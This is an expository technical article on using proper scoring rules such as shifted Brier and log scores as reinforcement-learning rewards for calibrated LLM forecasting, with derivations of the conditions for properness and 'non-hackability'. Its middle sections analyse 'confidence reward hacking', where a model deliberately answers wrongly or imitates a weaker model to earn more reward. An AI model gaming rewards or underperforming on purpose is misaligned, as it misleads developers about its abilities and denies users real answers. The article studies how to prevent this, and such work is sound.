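# Proper scoring rules and abstention in reinforcement learning for calibrated forecasting

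## Forecasts, stated confidence and the rewards that score them

A language model can forecast an event by giving an answer and a probability that the answer is right. Developers train models to do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many responses, a program assigns each one a number called the reward, and training makes higher-reward kinds of response more frequent. The reward often comes from a proper scoring rule, a type of formula that grew out of checking rain forecasts. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. In several experiments on ordinary question answering, rewards of this type cost models little or no accuracy. On questions about future events, however, training with one of them produced a model that answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, for no reason that is obvious from the theory of the reward.

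An example will fix ideas. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated tens of thousands of forecasting questions from news reports. One of their samples asks whom Ukraine's parliament will confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025. With the question come a line of background (a vote is due), a source of truth (the parliament's official announcement), a resolution date and a format for the answer (a full name). The correct answer is Yulia Svyrydenko. For a model whose training data stop before that summer this is a real forecast, although the people training it already know how things turned out. Suppose the model gives one of these responses:

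- "Yulia Svyrydenko", with 80% confidence;
- "Yulia Svyrydenko", with 10% confidence;
- "Unknown", with 0% confidence.

On a hard question, even a guess with 10% confidence can be the best anyone could do. When Chandak and colleagues asked their trained model for the official name of a celebrity's new AI voice service, it answered "Donna Voice" with 10% confidence, and the correct name was "Call Donna D."

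Let a be 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is not, let q be the confidence that the model states, and let p be the true probability that its answer is correct. Once the model has answered, the answer is either right or wrong, so in one sense p can only be 0 or 1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) concede this in a footnote to *Beyond Binary Rewards*, and add that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain. One can read p as the frequency with which the model is right across all questions on which it has evidence of about this strength.

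### Binary and open-ended questions

A binary question fixes the event in advance, so nothing the forecaster writes can change which event the score refers to. "Will Donald Trump win the 2024 US presidential election?" has two outcomes, and the forecaster gives one number, the probability of yes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), formally defines the forecast as the probability that Z = 1, where Z is 1 if the question resolves to yes. The forecaster reports this probability at some time before the resolution date, using only the information available at that time.

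On an open-ended question, the model has to write its own answer and attach a probability to it, so p depends on the answer it chooses. If it answers "Yulia Svyrydenko", p might be 0.1 or 0.8, depending on the evidence. If it names a retired footballer or writes "Unknown", p is practically 0. The model can therefore choose the event on which its confidence will be scored, including one whose outcome is practically certain.

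Chandak and colleagues accepted this complication for three reasons. Bad reasoning gets a yes-or-no question right about half the time, and training then reinforces it. Human-written questions from prediction markets are few and skewed towards certain topics. And many of the events most worth foreseeing are ones that nobody thought to list as options. But someone must then decide whether two strings, such as "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton", name the same thing. The researchers used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to decide this during training. It agreed with a second grading model on about 97% of responses, and a manual check found both models right at least 95% of the time. The value of a is therefore the grader's verdict, which has a small error rate.

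### Calibration and proper scoring rules

A forecaster is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 30% of the answers given 30% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how far a model falls short of this. To calculate it, one sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence (Damani and colleagues use ten), takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the fraction correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 30 right, then gives another 50 at 20% and gets 10 right. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the error is 0.15.

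A forecaster can easily achieve low calibration error by giving the long-run frequency of rain every morning, but that forecast contains no information specific to the day. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore distinguish calibration from sharpness, meaning how concentrated the forecasts are, and say forecasters should maximize sharpness subject to calibration. These criteria work well when the event is fixed, but on open-ended questions a model can satisfy both without giving a useful answer. If it writes "Unknown" at 0% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated because none of its answers is correct, and maximally sharp because it is always certain they are wrong.

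The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, combines the two qualities in one number. For a single answer it is the squared gap (q − a)². To turn it into a reward, where more is better, one changes the sign, which gives −(q − a)². The average reward for stating q, when the answer is correct with probability p, is then:

1. −[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]
2. = −[q² − 2pq + p]
3. = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

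Only the first term in the last line contains q, and it is largest, at zero, when q = p. The uniquely best confidence to state is therefore the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is strictly proper; a rule is merely proper if other statements may tie with the true probability for the best expected score. The second term, −p(1 − p), is constant only while the answer stays the same.

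Replacing the squared gap between q and a with the absolute gap, −|q − a|, gives a reward that is not proper. A forecaster with p = 0.3 scores −0.42 on average by stating 0.3 and −0.3 by stating 0, so this rule rewards exaggeration. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) class a recent training reward of nearly this form, with a smoothed measure of accuracy in place of a, as not proper. The logarithmic score, which gives log q for a correct answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, is proper like the Brier score, but its penalties can be arbitrarily large.

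### Three rewards and what they pay

The correctness-only reward is a, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, whatever the stated confidence. The pure Brier reward is −(q − a)². The shifted Brier reward is their sum, a − (q − a)², which simplifies to 2qa − q² because a² = a. The added a has expected value p, which does not depend on q, so the expected shifted reward is still highest at q = p. The table shows all three rewards for the responses about Ukraine, and what the two guesses would have earned if parliament had confirmed somebody else.

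| Response | Correctness-only | Pure Brier | Shifted Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name at 80%, correct | 1 | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| A name at 80%, wrong | 0 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| A name at 10%, correct | 1 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| A name at 10%, wrong | 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| "Unknown" at 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correctness-only column gives the model no incentive to state any particular confidence. Under the pure Brier reward, "Unknown" earns the highest possible reward, while the correct guess at 10% confidence earns the lowest in the table. The shifted reward more sensibly ranks any correct guess above "Unknown" and any wrong guess below it, though the differences are small at 10% confidence.

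Damani and colleagues derived the shifted reward by adding a correctness term to a Brier term, and call it the RLCR reward, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Chandak and colleagues derived the same formula differently. They started from the multi-outcome Brier score, which sums the squared gaps over all possible outcomes, and assumed that the model gives probability 0 to every answer except the one it writes. A correct answer then scores −(1 − q)² and a wrong one −1 − q². Adding 1 to both gives the shifted reward. They acknowledge that the assumption is not strictly true, since a model that gives one name a probability of 10% presumably gives other names some probability too.

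Papers use "Brier score" for different quantities. Chandak and colleagues use it for the shifted reward, which runs from −1 to 1, with higher being better. Damani and colleagues use it for the squared gap itself, which runs from 0 to 1, with lower being better. Tan and colleagues call the pure Brier reward "Brier Score" and the shifted one "Brier-1", a member of a family in which a number k sets the weight of the squared penalty. Scales can differ even within one paper. The prompt that Chandak and colleagues gave their model describes a score between −2 and 0, and for binary questions they use the pure Brier reward, from −1 to 0. Here "pure Brier" and "shifted Brier" always have the meanings given in the table. Chandak and colleagues also use a fourth reward, which adds a further point to the shifted Brier reward for a correct answer, making it 2a − (q − a)². With this accuracy bonus, the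 correct guess at 10% earns 1.19, while the wrong guess and "Unknown" earn the same as before.

### From reward to training step

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the standard way of training language models to reason. The model writes out its reasoning and gives a final answer, and a program computes the reward by comparing the answer with a known solution, without grading the reasoning. The usual reward is correctness-only, and Damani and colleagues object that it rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer. Training for calibrated forecasts changes this procedure only slightly. The model must also write down q, and the program computes the reward from q and a using one of the formulas above.

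Most of the experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for the mathematical model DeepSeekMath. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), which presents a later variant of GRPO, reports that GRPO avoids most of the computation this requires by comparing responses to the same question with one another.

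1. Sample. The model answers the same question several times, with enough randomness for the responses to differ. Chandak and colleagues draw eight.
2. Grade. The program computes a reward for each response.
3. Compare. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's own reward. The difference is the response's advantage.
4. Update. Training adjusts the model's weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so, in proportion to its size. A clipping rule keeps any one step from moving the model too far.

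Suppose two of eight responses are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Every word of a response receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to a useless or a decisive part of the reasoning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that practitioners often run GRPO with many samples per question because the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with the others for the same question.

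Original GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. In the example the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages grow to roughly 1.73 and −0.58. This normalisation stretches small differences in reward to a common scale. Chandak and colleagues leave it out, arguing that updates are steadier without it when rewards in a group vary little. With or without the division, the advantages are all zero when every reward in the group is equal, which *RePO* (2025) points out is common on questions that are much too easy or much too hard. GRPO also cannot reinforce an answer that the model never samples.

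### Three meanings of abstention

Researchers use "abstention" for behaviours that have little in common except caution.

The "Unknown" answer is a string that the model writes in the answer field, normally with confidence near 0. The training has no special rule for it. The grader compares it with "Yulia Svyrydenko", finds no match and marks it incorrect. When the stated confidence is 0, the shifted Brier formula gives it a reward of 0, the same as "Winston Churchill" would earn at 0%. Tan and colleagues therefore count abstentions as wrong answers wherever the grader does.

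The 50% hedge applies to binary questions, where a string cannot replace a forecast. A 50% forecast earns −0.25 under pure Brier whatever happens, and it is often a poor forecast because it ignores how often such events occur. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an example in which rain fell on three of ten occasions. Forecasting 30% every time scores 0.42 on Brier's original scale, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Forecasting 50% every time would score 0.50, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19.

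In rewarded abstention, the designers offer "I don't know" as an explicit action with its own reward, usually 0. Tan and colleagues describe a scheme of this kind by Kalai and co-authors: a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold that the designers choose. If p is the model's probability of being correct, answering has a positive expected value when p > (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which simplifies to p > t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model that is less than 75% sure has a higher expected score if it abstains. The designers want the model to abstain below the threshold, whereas a model that answers "Unknown" to a forecasting question fails to give the best guess they asked for.

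### From rain forecasts to language models

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, worried that forecasters who knew how the bureau would score them might tailor their forecasts to the score, which he called "hedging" or "playing the system". He wanted a score that gave them no incentive to do this. His paper also contains an early calibration table for 85 forecasts of rain. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time. His scheme required the forecaster to spread the probability over a fixed list of classes that covered every possible outcome. For the rain forecasts, the only classes were rain and no rain.

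The general theory developed over the following decades. Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea of a proper score to Good in 1952 and the name to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. McCarthy characterised proper scoring rules for finite sets of outcomes in 1956. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), they became a standard tool in meteorology, economics and psychology in the 1970s. Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 paper covers forecasts of almost any kind. Their central theorem is that, under mild conditions, a rule is proper exactly when a truthful forecaster's expected score is a convex function of the forecast and the rule follows from that function's tangents.

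Researchers were late to begin using proper scoring rules to train language models. The earliest example of reinforcement learning with a Brier-based reward that Tan and colleagues cite dates from 2024, and in 2025 Damani and colleagues wrote that proper scoring rules had still seen little use. That same year, Turtel and co-authors trained a model on binary forecasting questions with Brier scores and GRPO. Several of these early methods trained mainly for calibration and treated accuracy as secondary. Tan and colleagues credit Damani and colleagues with the first successful attempt to train reasoning and confidence together. The older literature was of limited help with this because it mostly took the event being forecast as given. The closest precedent that Tan and colleagues found is a 1966 paper by Shuford and co-authors, who considered adding a fixed reward when the correct answer is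 among those the respondent offers.

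## Theory of incentives: when a reward pays for a deliberately wrong answer

A proper scoring rule does not by itself give a model a reason to choose an answer that is likely to be correct. On an open-ended question, a proper reward can be higher for "Unknown" at 0% confidence than for a sincere guess at 30%. Tan and colleagues use the term "confidence reward hacking" for cases where a model deliberately answers wrongly, or does not answer, because a wrong answer with low confidence earns more reward than a real attempt. The model need not plan this, because if such answers earn more reward, training makes them more frequent. One can work out from a reward's formula, before any training, whether it encourages this behaviour.

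### The condition for properness

All the rewards discussed here consist of two functions of the stated confidence: f(q), which a correct answer earns, and g(q), which a wrong answer earns. For the shifted Brier reward, f(q) = 2q − q² and g(q) = −q². If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward for stating q is

p f(q) + (1 − p) g(q).

A proper reward makes this largest at q = p. Its slope with respect to q must therefore be zero at that point, for every p between 0 and 1:

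p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0,

where the prime marks a slope. Rearranging gives f′(q)/(1 − q) = −g′(q)/q at every q. Call this common value s(q). Then f′(q) = (1 − q)s(q) and g′(q) = −q s(q), and the slope of the expected reward simplifies to (p − q)s(q). Where s is positive, the expected reward climbs as q approaches p from below and drops once q has passed it, so the true probability is the only optimum. The Brier score has s = 2 at every confidence. The logarithmic score has s = 1/(q(1 − q)), which is very large near 0 and near 1. For the correctness-only reward s is 0, and every statement of confidence ties with every other.

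Tan and colleagues credit Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) with proving a version of the condition, and Schervish (1989) with generalising it. The 1966 paper, *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, looked for ways of scoring students under which a student gets the highest expected score only by reporting honest degrees of belief. Because the condition involves only slopes, a designer can add or subtract a point for every correct answer without changing whether the reward is proper, though this has a large effect on the choice of answer.

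### The best-case expected reward

Suppose a model states exactly q = p. Its expected reward is then p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p), a function of p alone, which may be called M(p). Its slope is

M′(p) = f(p) − g(p) + [p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p)] = f(p) − g(p),

because the part in square brackets is the expression that properness sets to zero. The result has a simple reading. If the model becomes slightly more likely to be right, it swaps a little of what wrong answers earn for a little of what correct answers earn, and the small adjustment to its stated confidence costs nothing. A better answer is therefore worth having only where f(p) is larger than g(p).

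The table applies this to the three rewards introduced earlier, to the accuracy bonus, and to two rewards that combine a point for correctness with a harsher penalty. The last column shows when a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence, which earns 0 under all six rewards, beats an honest answer.

| Reward | f(q) | g(q) | f(p) − g(p) | M(p) | Certain error pays more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
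| Correctness-only | 1 | 0 | 1 | p | never |
| Pure Brier | −(1 − q)² | −q² | 2p − 1 | −p(1 − p) | for every p between 0 and 1 |
| Shifted Brier | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | 2p | p² | never |
| Correctness point, doubled Brier penalty | 1 − 2(1 − q)² | −2q² | 4p − 1 | 2p² − p | p below 0.5 |
| Correctness point plus log score | 1 + ln q | ln(1 − q) | 1 + ln(p/(1 − p)) | p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | p below about 0.65 |
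| Shifted Brier with accuracy bonus | 2 − (1 − q)² | −q² | 1 + 2p | p + p² | never |

When the reward is only the negative Brier score, a model that is sure its answer is wrong and reports 0% confidence gets the maximum reward of 0, the same as a model that is sure its answer is right and reports 100%. Any answer the model is unsure of has a lower expected reward. A model that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence averages −0.09, so it would earn more by writing gibberish and reporting 0%.

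Doubling the Brier penalty produces a less obvious failure. M falls until p = 0.25 and then rises, but it stays negative until p = 0.5. Between these values, a slightly better answer earns more than a slightly worse one, but an answer that is certain to be wrong earns more than either. An answer with p = 0.4 averages −0.08, the same as one with p = 0.1. The range is wider with the log score, where M is lowest near p = 0.27, at about −0.31, and becomes positive only above p = 0.648.

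The slope of f(p) − g(p) is s(p), which is never negative for a proper reward. M is therefore convex, meaning its slope never decreases as p grows, so if M falls anywhere, it starts falling at p = 0. To check a proper reward for confidence reward hacking, it is enough to compare the rewards for a correct and a wrong answer, both at 0% confidence. If the reward for the correct answer is at least as high, M never falls. Pure Brier gives −1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one, so it fails. The accuracy bonus gives 1 and 0, so it passes comfortably. The shifted Brier reward gives 0 for both, so it only just passes.

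### How much a correct answer must earn

Damani and colleagues proved the result for the shifted Brier reward in Theorem 1 of their paper. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals that answer's probability of being correct. When confidence is set this way, the answer most likely to be correct has the highest expected reward. Damani and colleagues had worried that a model might sacrifice accuracy to get a small calibration penalty, but the theorem shows that this can't increase its expected reward.

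Their proof covers a broader class, in which a correct answer earns a fixed amount λ and a proper penalty S(q, a) is subtracted whether the answer is right or wrong. The second part of the theorem holds exactly when

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

The left side is the additional penalty a model receives for being right rather than wrong after stating confidence p. With the Brier penalty, it equals 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so λ = 1 is the smallest sufficient value. With the log penalty, it equals ln((1 − p)/p), which is 4.6 at p = 1%, 9.2 at p = 0.01%, and grows without limit as p approaches 0. However many points a correct answer earns, the additional penalty exceeds them when p is small enough, which is why the theorem requires a bounded penalty.

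A designer can avoid the problem by not letting the model state very low confidence. Tan and colleagues divided the log penalty by ln 202, about 5.3. They had the model state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, then converted that number so that the lowest confidence was 1/202, or about 0.5%. At that confidence a correct answer earns exactly 0 and a wrong one slightly less than 0, so a deliberate error gains nothing. They point out that Shuford and co-authors described a "truncated logarithmic scoring system" in 1966.

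### Imitating a less able model

Tan and colleagues point out that a model can always make itself worse, so a high M(p) at, say, p = 10% matters even if the model has no answer with a 10% chance of being correct. Suppose the model can succeed on a question with probability c, and let p be any lower probability. If it tries its best a fraction p/c of the time and writes gibberish otherwise, it succeeds with probability (p/c) × c = p. If it also states p as its confidence, its expected reward is M(p). When M(p) is higher than M(c), this is a loophole because the model earns more by making itself worse.

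Because M is convex, the only lower value worth imitating is zero. With the doubled Brier penalty, a model with c = 0.4 averages −0.08 if it always tries, −0.12 if it tries half the time, and 0 if it never tries. The reward on each question is therefore highest for either a full attempt or no attempt, depending on how hard the question is. Tan and colleagues warn that this can make hacking difficult to notice. A model may give up on the hard questions in a dataset while improving on the rest, and overall accuracy may even rise.

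They call a reward that leaves no such loophole "non-hackable confidence", and they characterise it by three conditions. The function s must exist, so that f and g have the matching slopes derived above; s must not be negative; and f must be at least as large as g at the low end of the confidence scale. A reward that meets all three is weakly non-hackable. If s is also positive everywhere, the reward is strictly non-hackable, which means that honest confidence and full effort are the only optimum rather than one of several. The correctness-only reward is weakly non-hackable because it rewards effort but does not depend on the stated confidence. They also want the reward for a correct answer to rise with the stated confidence and the reward for a wrong answer to fall, and they prove that every proper reward already does this.

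This result extends the earlier theorem less than it appears to. Tan and colleagues present it as a generalisation because the reward for correctness may now vary with confidence, but any proper pair f and g can be rewritten as one point for a correct answer minus a penalty of 1 − f(q) when right and −g(q) when wrong. That penalty is itself proper, so the condition that Damani and colleagues found applies, and it reduces to the same requirement, f(p) ≥ g(p). The later paper does reduce the condition to a single point on the scale and give a recipe for building every reward that meets it.

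The term "non-hackable" can mislead when it describes a reward over only part of the scale. By Tan and colleagues' definition, pure Brier is non-hackable for p between 0.5 and 1, because M rises there, but a model with p = 0.9 still earns more under pure Brier by deliberately answering wrongly at 0% confidence. The same problem affects their construction for designers who want a model to abstain when its chances are poor. They take a non-hackable reward and subtract f(t) from what correct answers earn and g(t) from what wrong ones earn, where t is the intended threshold for abstaining. Applied to the shifted Brier reward with t = 0.3, this gives M(p) = (p − 0.3)². M does start to rise at 0.3, but a deliberately wrong answer at 0% now earns 0.09, and an honest answer earns less than that until p reaches 0.6. To put the break-even point at 0.3, the designer can instead subtract 0.3 from the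 shifted Brier reward for every correct answer, which gives M(p) = p² − 0.3p.

### Averaging over thresholds

The shifted Brier reward can also be derived without the Brier score, from the threshold test of Kalai and co-authors. In that test, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so a model should answer only if it is more than t confident. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the model state a confidence q and considered how it would have scored on such tests at every threshold if it answered whenever t was at most q and abstained otherwise.

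They first rescale the points so that no penalty becomes very large. At threshold t, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and abstaining 2t − 1. Answering has an expected value of 2p − 1, so it still beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. If all thresholds between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average is as follows.

1. On the thresholds from 0 to q the model answers. This contributes q if the answer is correct and −q if it is wrong.
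2. On the thresholds from q to 1 it abstains. The average of 2t − 1 over this stretch contributes q − q² in either case.
3. The total is 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, or 2qa − q².

This is the shifted Brier reward. The derivation also shows why honesty is optimal. Suppose p = 0.3 and the model states q = 0.5. It then answers the tests with thresholds between 0.3 and 0.5, where it should have abstained. At t = 0.4, for example, it gets −0.4 on average by answering, instead of −0.2 by abstaining. Integrated over these thresholds, the loss is (q − p)² = 0.04. A model that states too low a probability loses in the same way, by abstaining on tests it should have answered.

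This reward only just passes the comparison at 0% confidence because a model that states 0% abstains on practically every test, and its answer doesn't affect its score when it abstains.

If a designer gives threshold t a weight u(t), the same calculation produces a reward whose function s in the properness condition is s(q) = 2u(q). Wu and colleagues also try weights proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), which emphasise users who want an answer at any risk and users who tolerate almost no error. They use only thresholds between a small number ε and 1 − ε, which produces a clipped log score. With L = ln((1 − ε)/ε), a correct answer earns ln(q/ε)/L and a wrong one earns ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε))/L, where any q outside the range is moved to its nearest end. Correct answers earn between 0 and 1, and wrong ones between 0 and −1. Both earn 0 at the lowest confidence, so the clipped log score passes the test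 that the unclipped one fails.

Without the rescaling, equally likely thresholds give a reward of q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, a rule that Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. A wrong answer at 99% confidence loses about 3.6 points under this rule, compared with 0.98 under shifted Brier, because tests with thresholds near 1 have penalties of up to 99 points and dominate the average. The reward therefore depends on the units in which each test is scored, even when all thresholds are weighted equally.

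The weights also determine whether overestimating or underestimating p is penalised more. If p = 0.5, a model loses 0.16 under shifted Brier whether it states 0.9 or 0.1. Under the hybrid, which puts more weight on high thresholds, it loses about 0.40 by stating 0.9 and 0.11 by stating 0.1. Tan and colleagues use this to order non-hackable rewards by how heavily they penalise overconfidence. Shifted Brier, which penalises both directions equally, is in the middle.

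They also prove the converse of the averaging result: every weakly non-hackable reward is a weighted average of threshold tests, plus a fixed bonus of zero or more for correct answers, plus a constant. Of the rewards in the table, shifted Brier is the plain average of the tests with no bonus, and the accuracy bonus adds 1 point to it for a correct answer. The correctness-only reward consists entirely of the bonus. Pure Brier equals shifted Brier minus a, so it is the same average with a 1-point penalty for correct answers.

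Much of this theory predates its use in training language models. Tan and colleagues note that Shuford and co-authors had a nearly identical integral formula in 1966, which differs only in the limits of integration for wrong answers. The proof by Damani and colleagues uses a representation of proper scoring rules named partly after Leonard Savage, whose paper on eliciting personal probabilities appeared in 1971. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) described a single method of comparing forecasters that covers all proper scoring rules and all simple two-decision problems, such as whether to answer or abstain at threshold t.

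### Why pure Brier is harmless on binary questions

When the question specifies the event, the penalty for uncertainty in the pure Brier reward does not affect the forecaster's behaviour. If the probability of yes is 0.3, a forecaster who states q receives −(q − 0.3)² − 0.21 on average. The 0.21 is the penalty for uncertainty, and it is the same for every q. On an open-ended question, the corresponding term is −p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model's answer is correct. The model can make this term zero by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong.

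The same is true if the model must write "yes" or "no" and then its confidence in that answer. With a 30% chance of yes, the honest responses are "yes" at 30% and "no" at 70%, and both average −0.21 under pure Brier. The model may pick the less likely side, but a reader can recover the same forecast from either response. Under shifted Brier, the two responses would average 0.09 and 0.49, so that rule would also favour the likelier side. The model can exploit pure Brier only if it can write something other than the two permitted answers and have it marked wrong. Chandak and colleagues could therefore use pure Brier for their binary questions without contradicting the theory, even though the same formula would reward "Unknown" on their open-ended ones.

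### What the theorems assume

M(p) is the reward of a model that knows p. Under shifted Brier, a model that has probability p of being right but states q earns an average of p² − (q − p)² = q(2p − q), which is negative when q is more than twice p. For example, a model that has a 5% chance of being right on a hard question but states 15% averages −0.0075, and would have done better with "Unknown" at 0%. With the accuracy bonus, the model can overstate its confidence by more before an attempt stops being worthwhile. At p = 0.05, the limit is a stated confidence of about 28%.

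Overconfidence of this size is common at the start of training. Before any reinforcement learning, the model that Damani and colleagues used answered 39.7% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions with source paragraphs, and the mean squared gap between its confidence and the outcome was 0.53. Its average shifted Brier reward was therefore about −0.13, lower than it would have earned by writing "Unknown" at 0% every time. The model still learned to answer well, so a bad start does not always lead to "Unknown". The theorem could not guarantee this at the start of training, however, because it assumes that the model's confidence is already correct.

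Rounding weakens the guarantee in a similar way. Tan and colleagues prove that if a model can state only certain values, the best one is always the one just above or just below the true probability. That value may be 0%, where the shifted Brier reward for a correct answer is zero. For example, if a model states its confidence in steps of ten percentage points, its best report for a guess with a 3% chance of being right is 0%, and the guess then gets the same reward as "Unknown".

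The theorems also assume that training reaches the optimum. They rank finished models by expected reward but do not establish which one training will produce from a particular starting model and a limited number of sampled responses. Their predictions about training can therefore be wrong in both directions. A correctness point plus the log score favours a deliberately wrong answer on any question with p below about 0.65, but Damani and colleagues, who saw a complete collapse into non-answers with this reward on an artificial guessing task, saw no sign of one on HotpotQA. They suspect that the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. The shifted Brier reward never favours a deliberate error by a calibrated model. However, when the best available guess has a 2% chance of being correct, making that guess raises the expected reward by only 0.0004 points. Any positive gain is enough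 for the theorems, but training may not pick up one this small.

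## Theory of learning: why correct guesses at low confidence are reinforced weakly

A model can learn to answer "Unknown" even when a guess has the highest expected reward. Training does little to encourage guessing if a guess earns only slightly more than "Unknown", or if the model has stopped sampling guesses. Chandak and colleagues proposed this kind of explanation for their model's "Unknown" answers. They suggested that being correct at low confidence has little effect on the shifted Brier reward, which hurts exploration on hard questions.

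### The size of the incentive

Suppose the model's best guess on a hard question has a 10% chance of being correct. Its expected rewards are:

| Response | Shifted Brier | With accuracy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at 60% confidence | −0.24 | −0.14 |
| "Unknown" at 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Guess at 0% | 0 | 0.10 |
| Guess at 10% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

If a guess has probability p of being correct, guessing honestly earns p² more expected reward than answering "Unknown" under the shifted Brier reward, and p + p² more with the accuracy bonus. At p = 10%, these margins are 0.01 and 0.11. The bonus multiplies the incentive to guess by 1 + 1/p, which is 11 at p = 10% and 51 at p = 2%.

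Part of this factor only reflects a larger reward scale, because the bonus also makes the reward noisier. Under shifted Brier, a calibrated guess at 10% confidence earns 0.19 if correct and −0.01 if wrong, with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.06. With the bonus, the mean is 0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.36, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation less than doubles, from 0.17 to 0.31. The number of independent guesses needed for the expected average to be two standard errors above zero falls from about 144 to about 43.

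The scale still matters, because the reward for guessing is only one of several influences on the model's weights. Chandak and colleagues, for example, also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour and for writing answers in the wrong format, and neither penalty grows when the designer adds a bonus. The other questions in the batch also affect the weights. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that a question contributes almost nothing to the expected update when the standard deviation of its rewards is small, however far the model is from the best response. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the update for the whole batch, so such a question still contributes little compared with the others. Under shifted Brier, the rewards for a question that the model answers at 50% confidence with p = 0.5 have a standard deviation of 0.5,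 about eight times that of the hard guess. The bonus reduces this ratio to just under three.

### Starting from overconfidence

Under shifted Brier, a model that starts out overconfident gains much more from switching to "Unknown" than from then switching to an honest guess. If it guesses at 60% confidence when its chance of being correct is p = 0.1, its average reward is −0.24. Switching to "Unknown" gains 0.24, and switching from there to an honest guess at 10% confidence gains only 0.01 more. With the accuracy bonus, the two gains are 0.14 and 0.11.

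The model could instead keep its guess and lower its confidence to a calibrated 10%. This gains 0.25 under either reward, while giving up gains 0.24 under shifted Brier. Which change training reinforces depends largely on which responses the model samples. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that in this kind of training, the model learns only from the confidence values that appear in its sampled responses. If a model states 60% or more with nearly every guess and occasionally writes "Unknown" at 0%, then "Unknown" will be the best response in most groups that contain it.

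One of Chandak and colleagues' comparisons of training data suggests that their model started near the point where attempting a question earns about as much as writing "Unknown". Before training, Qwen3-8B answered 19.3% of the open-ended validation questions correctly and had an average shifted Brier reward of −0.009, slightly below the zero it would have earned by always writing "Unknown". Adding a point for each correct answer raises the average to 0.184, which makes a typical attempt clearly better than "Unknown". The shifted Brier average includes easy questions, so attempts at the hard ones probably earned well below zero under that reward.

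Once a model has settled on "Unknown" at 0%, it has no gradual way back under shifted Brier. If it replaces "Unknown" with a name but still states 0%, it gains nothing, and if it keeps "Unknown" but states 10%, it loses 0.01. It gains only by changing both. With the accuracy bonus, a name at 0% earns more than "Unknown", so *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) recommends giving a correct answer more than the one point that shifted Brier adds to pure Brier. Without the bonus, a language model can still recover by writing a name and a suitable confidence in the same response, but it has to do so often enough for training to reinforce it.

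### Why "Unknown" sustains itself

GRPO can reinforce a correct guess only if the model makes one. If the model guesses in 75% of its responses to a question and each guess has a 10% chance of being correct, about 46% of groups of eight responses contain a correct answer. If it guesses in only 1% of responses, with the same chance of being correct, fewer than 1% of groups contain one. If all eight responses are "Unknown" at 0%, the model learns nothing from the group.

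The same point can be put as a formula. Let x be the probability that the model guesses, v the corresponding log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), and m the amount by which a guess beats "Unknown" on average. The expected reward is xm, and its slope with respect to v is

x(1 − x)m.

The factor x(1 − x) is 0.19 when x is 75% and 0.0099 when x is 1%, so the push towards guessing is about 19 times weaker once guesses have become rare, even if guessing is the better choice. The bonus makes m larger but does not remove this factor.

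Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. One might expect it to restore guessing in a model that used to answer nearly everything. Che and colleagues show that the usual form of the penalty has the same weakness. With strength β and original log-odds v₀, the combined slope is

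x(1 − x)[m − β(v − v₀)],

so the pull back towards the original model fades together with the reward signal. If one measured the divergence in the opposite direction, the pull would not vanish in this way, but that is not the form in common use.

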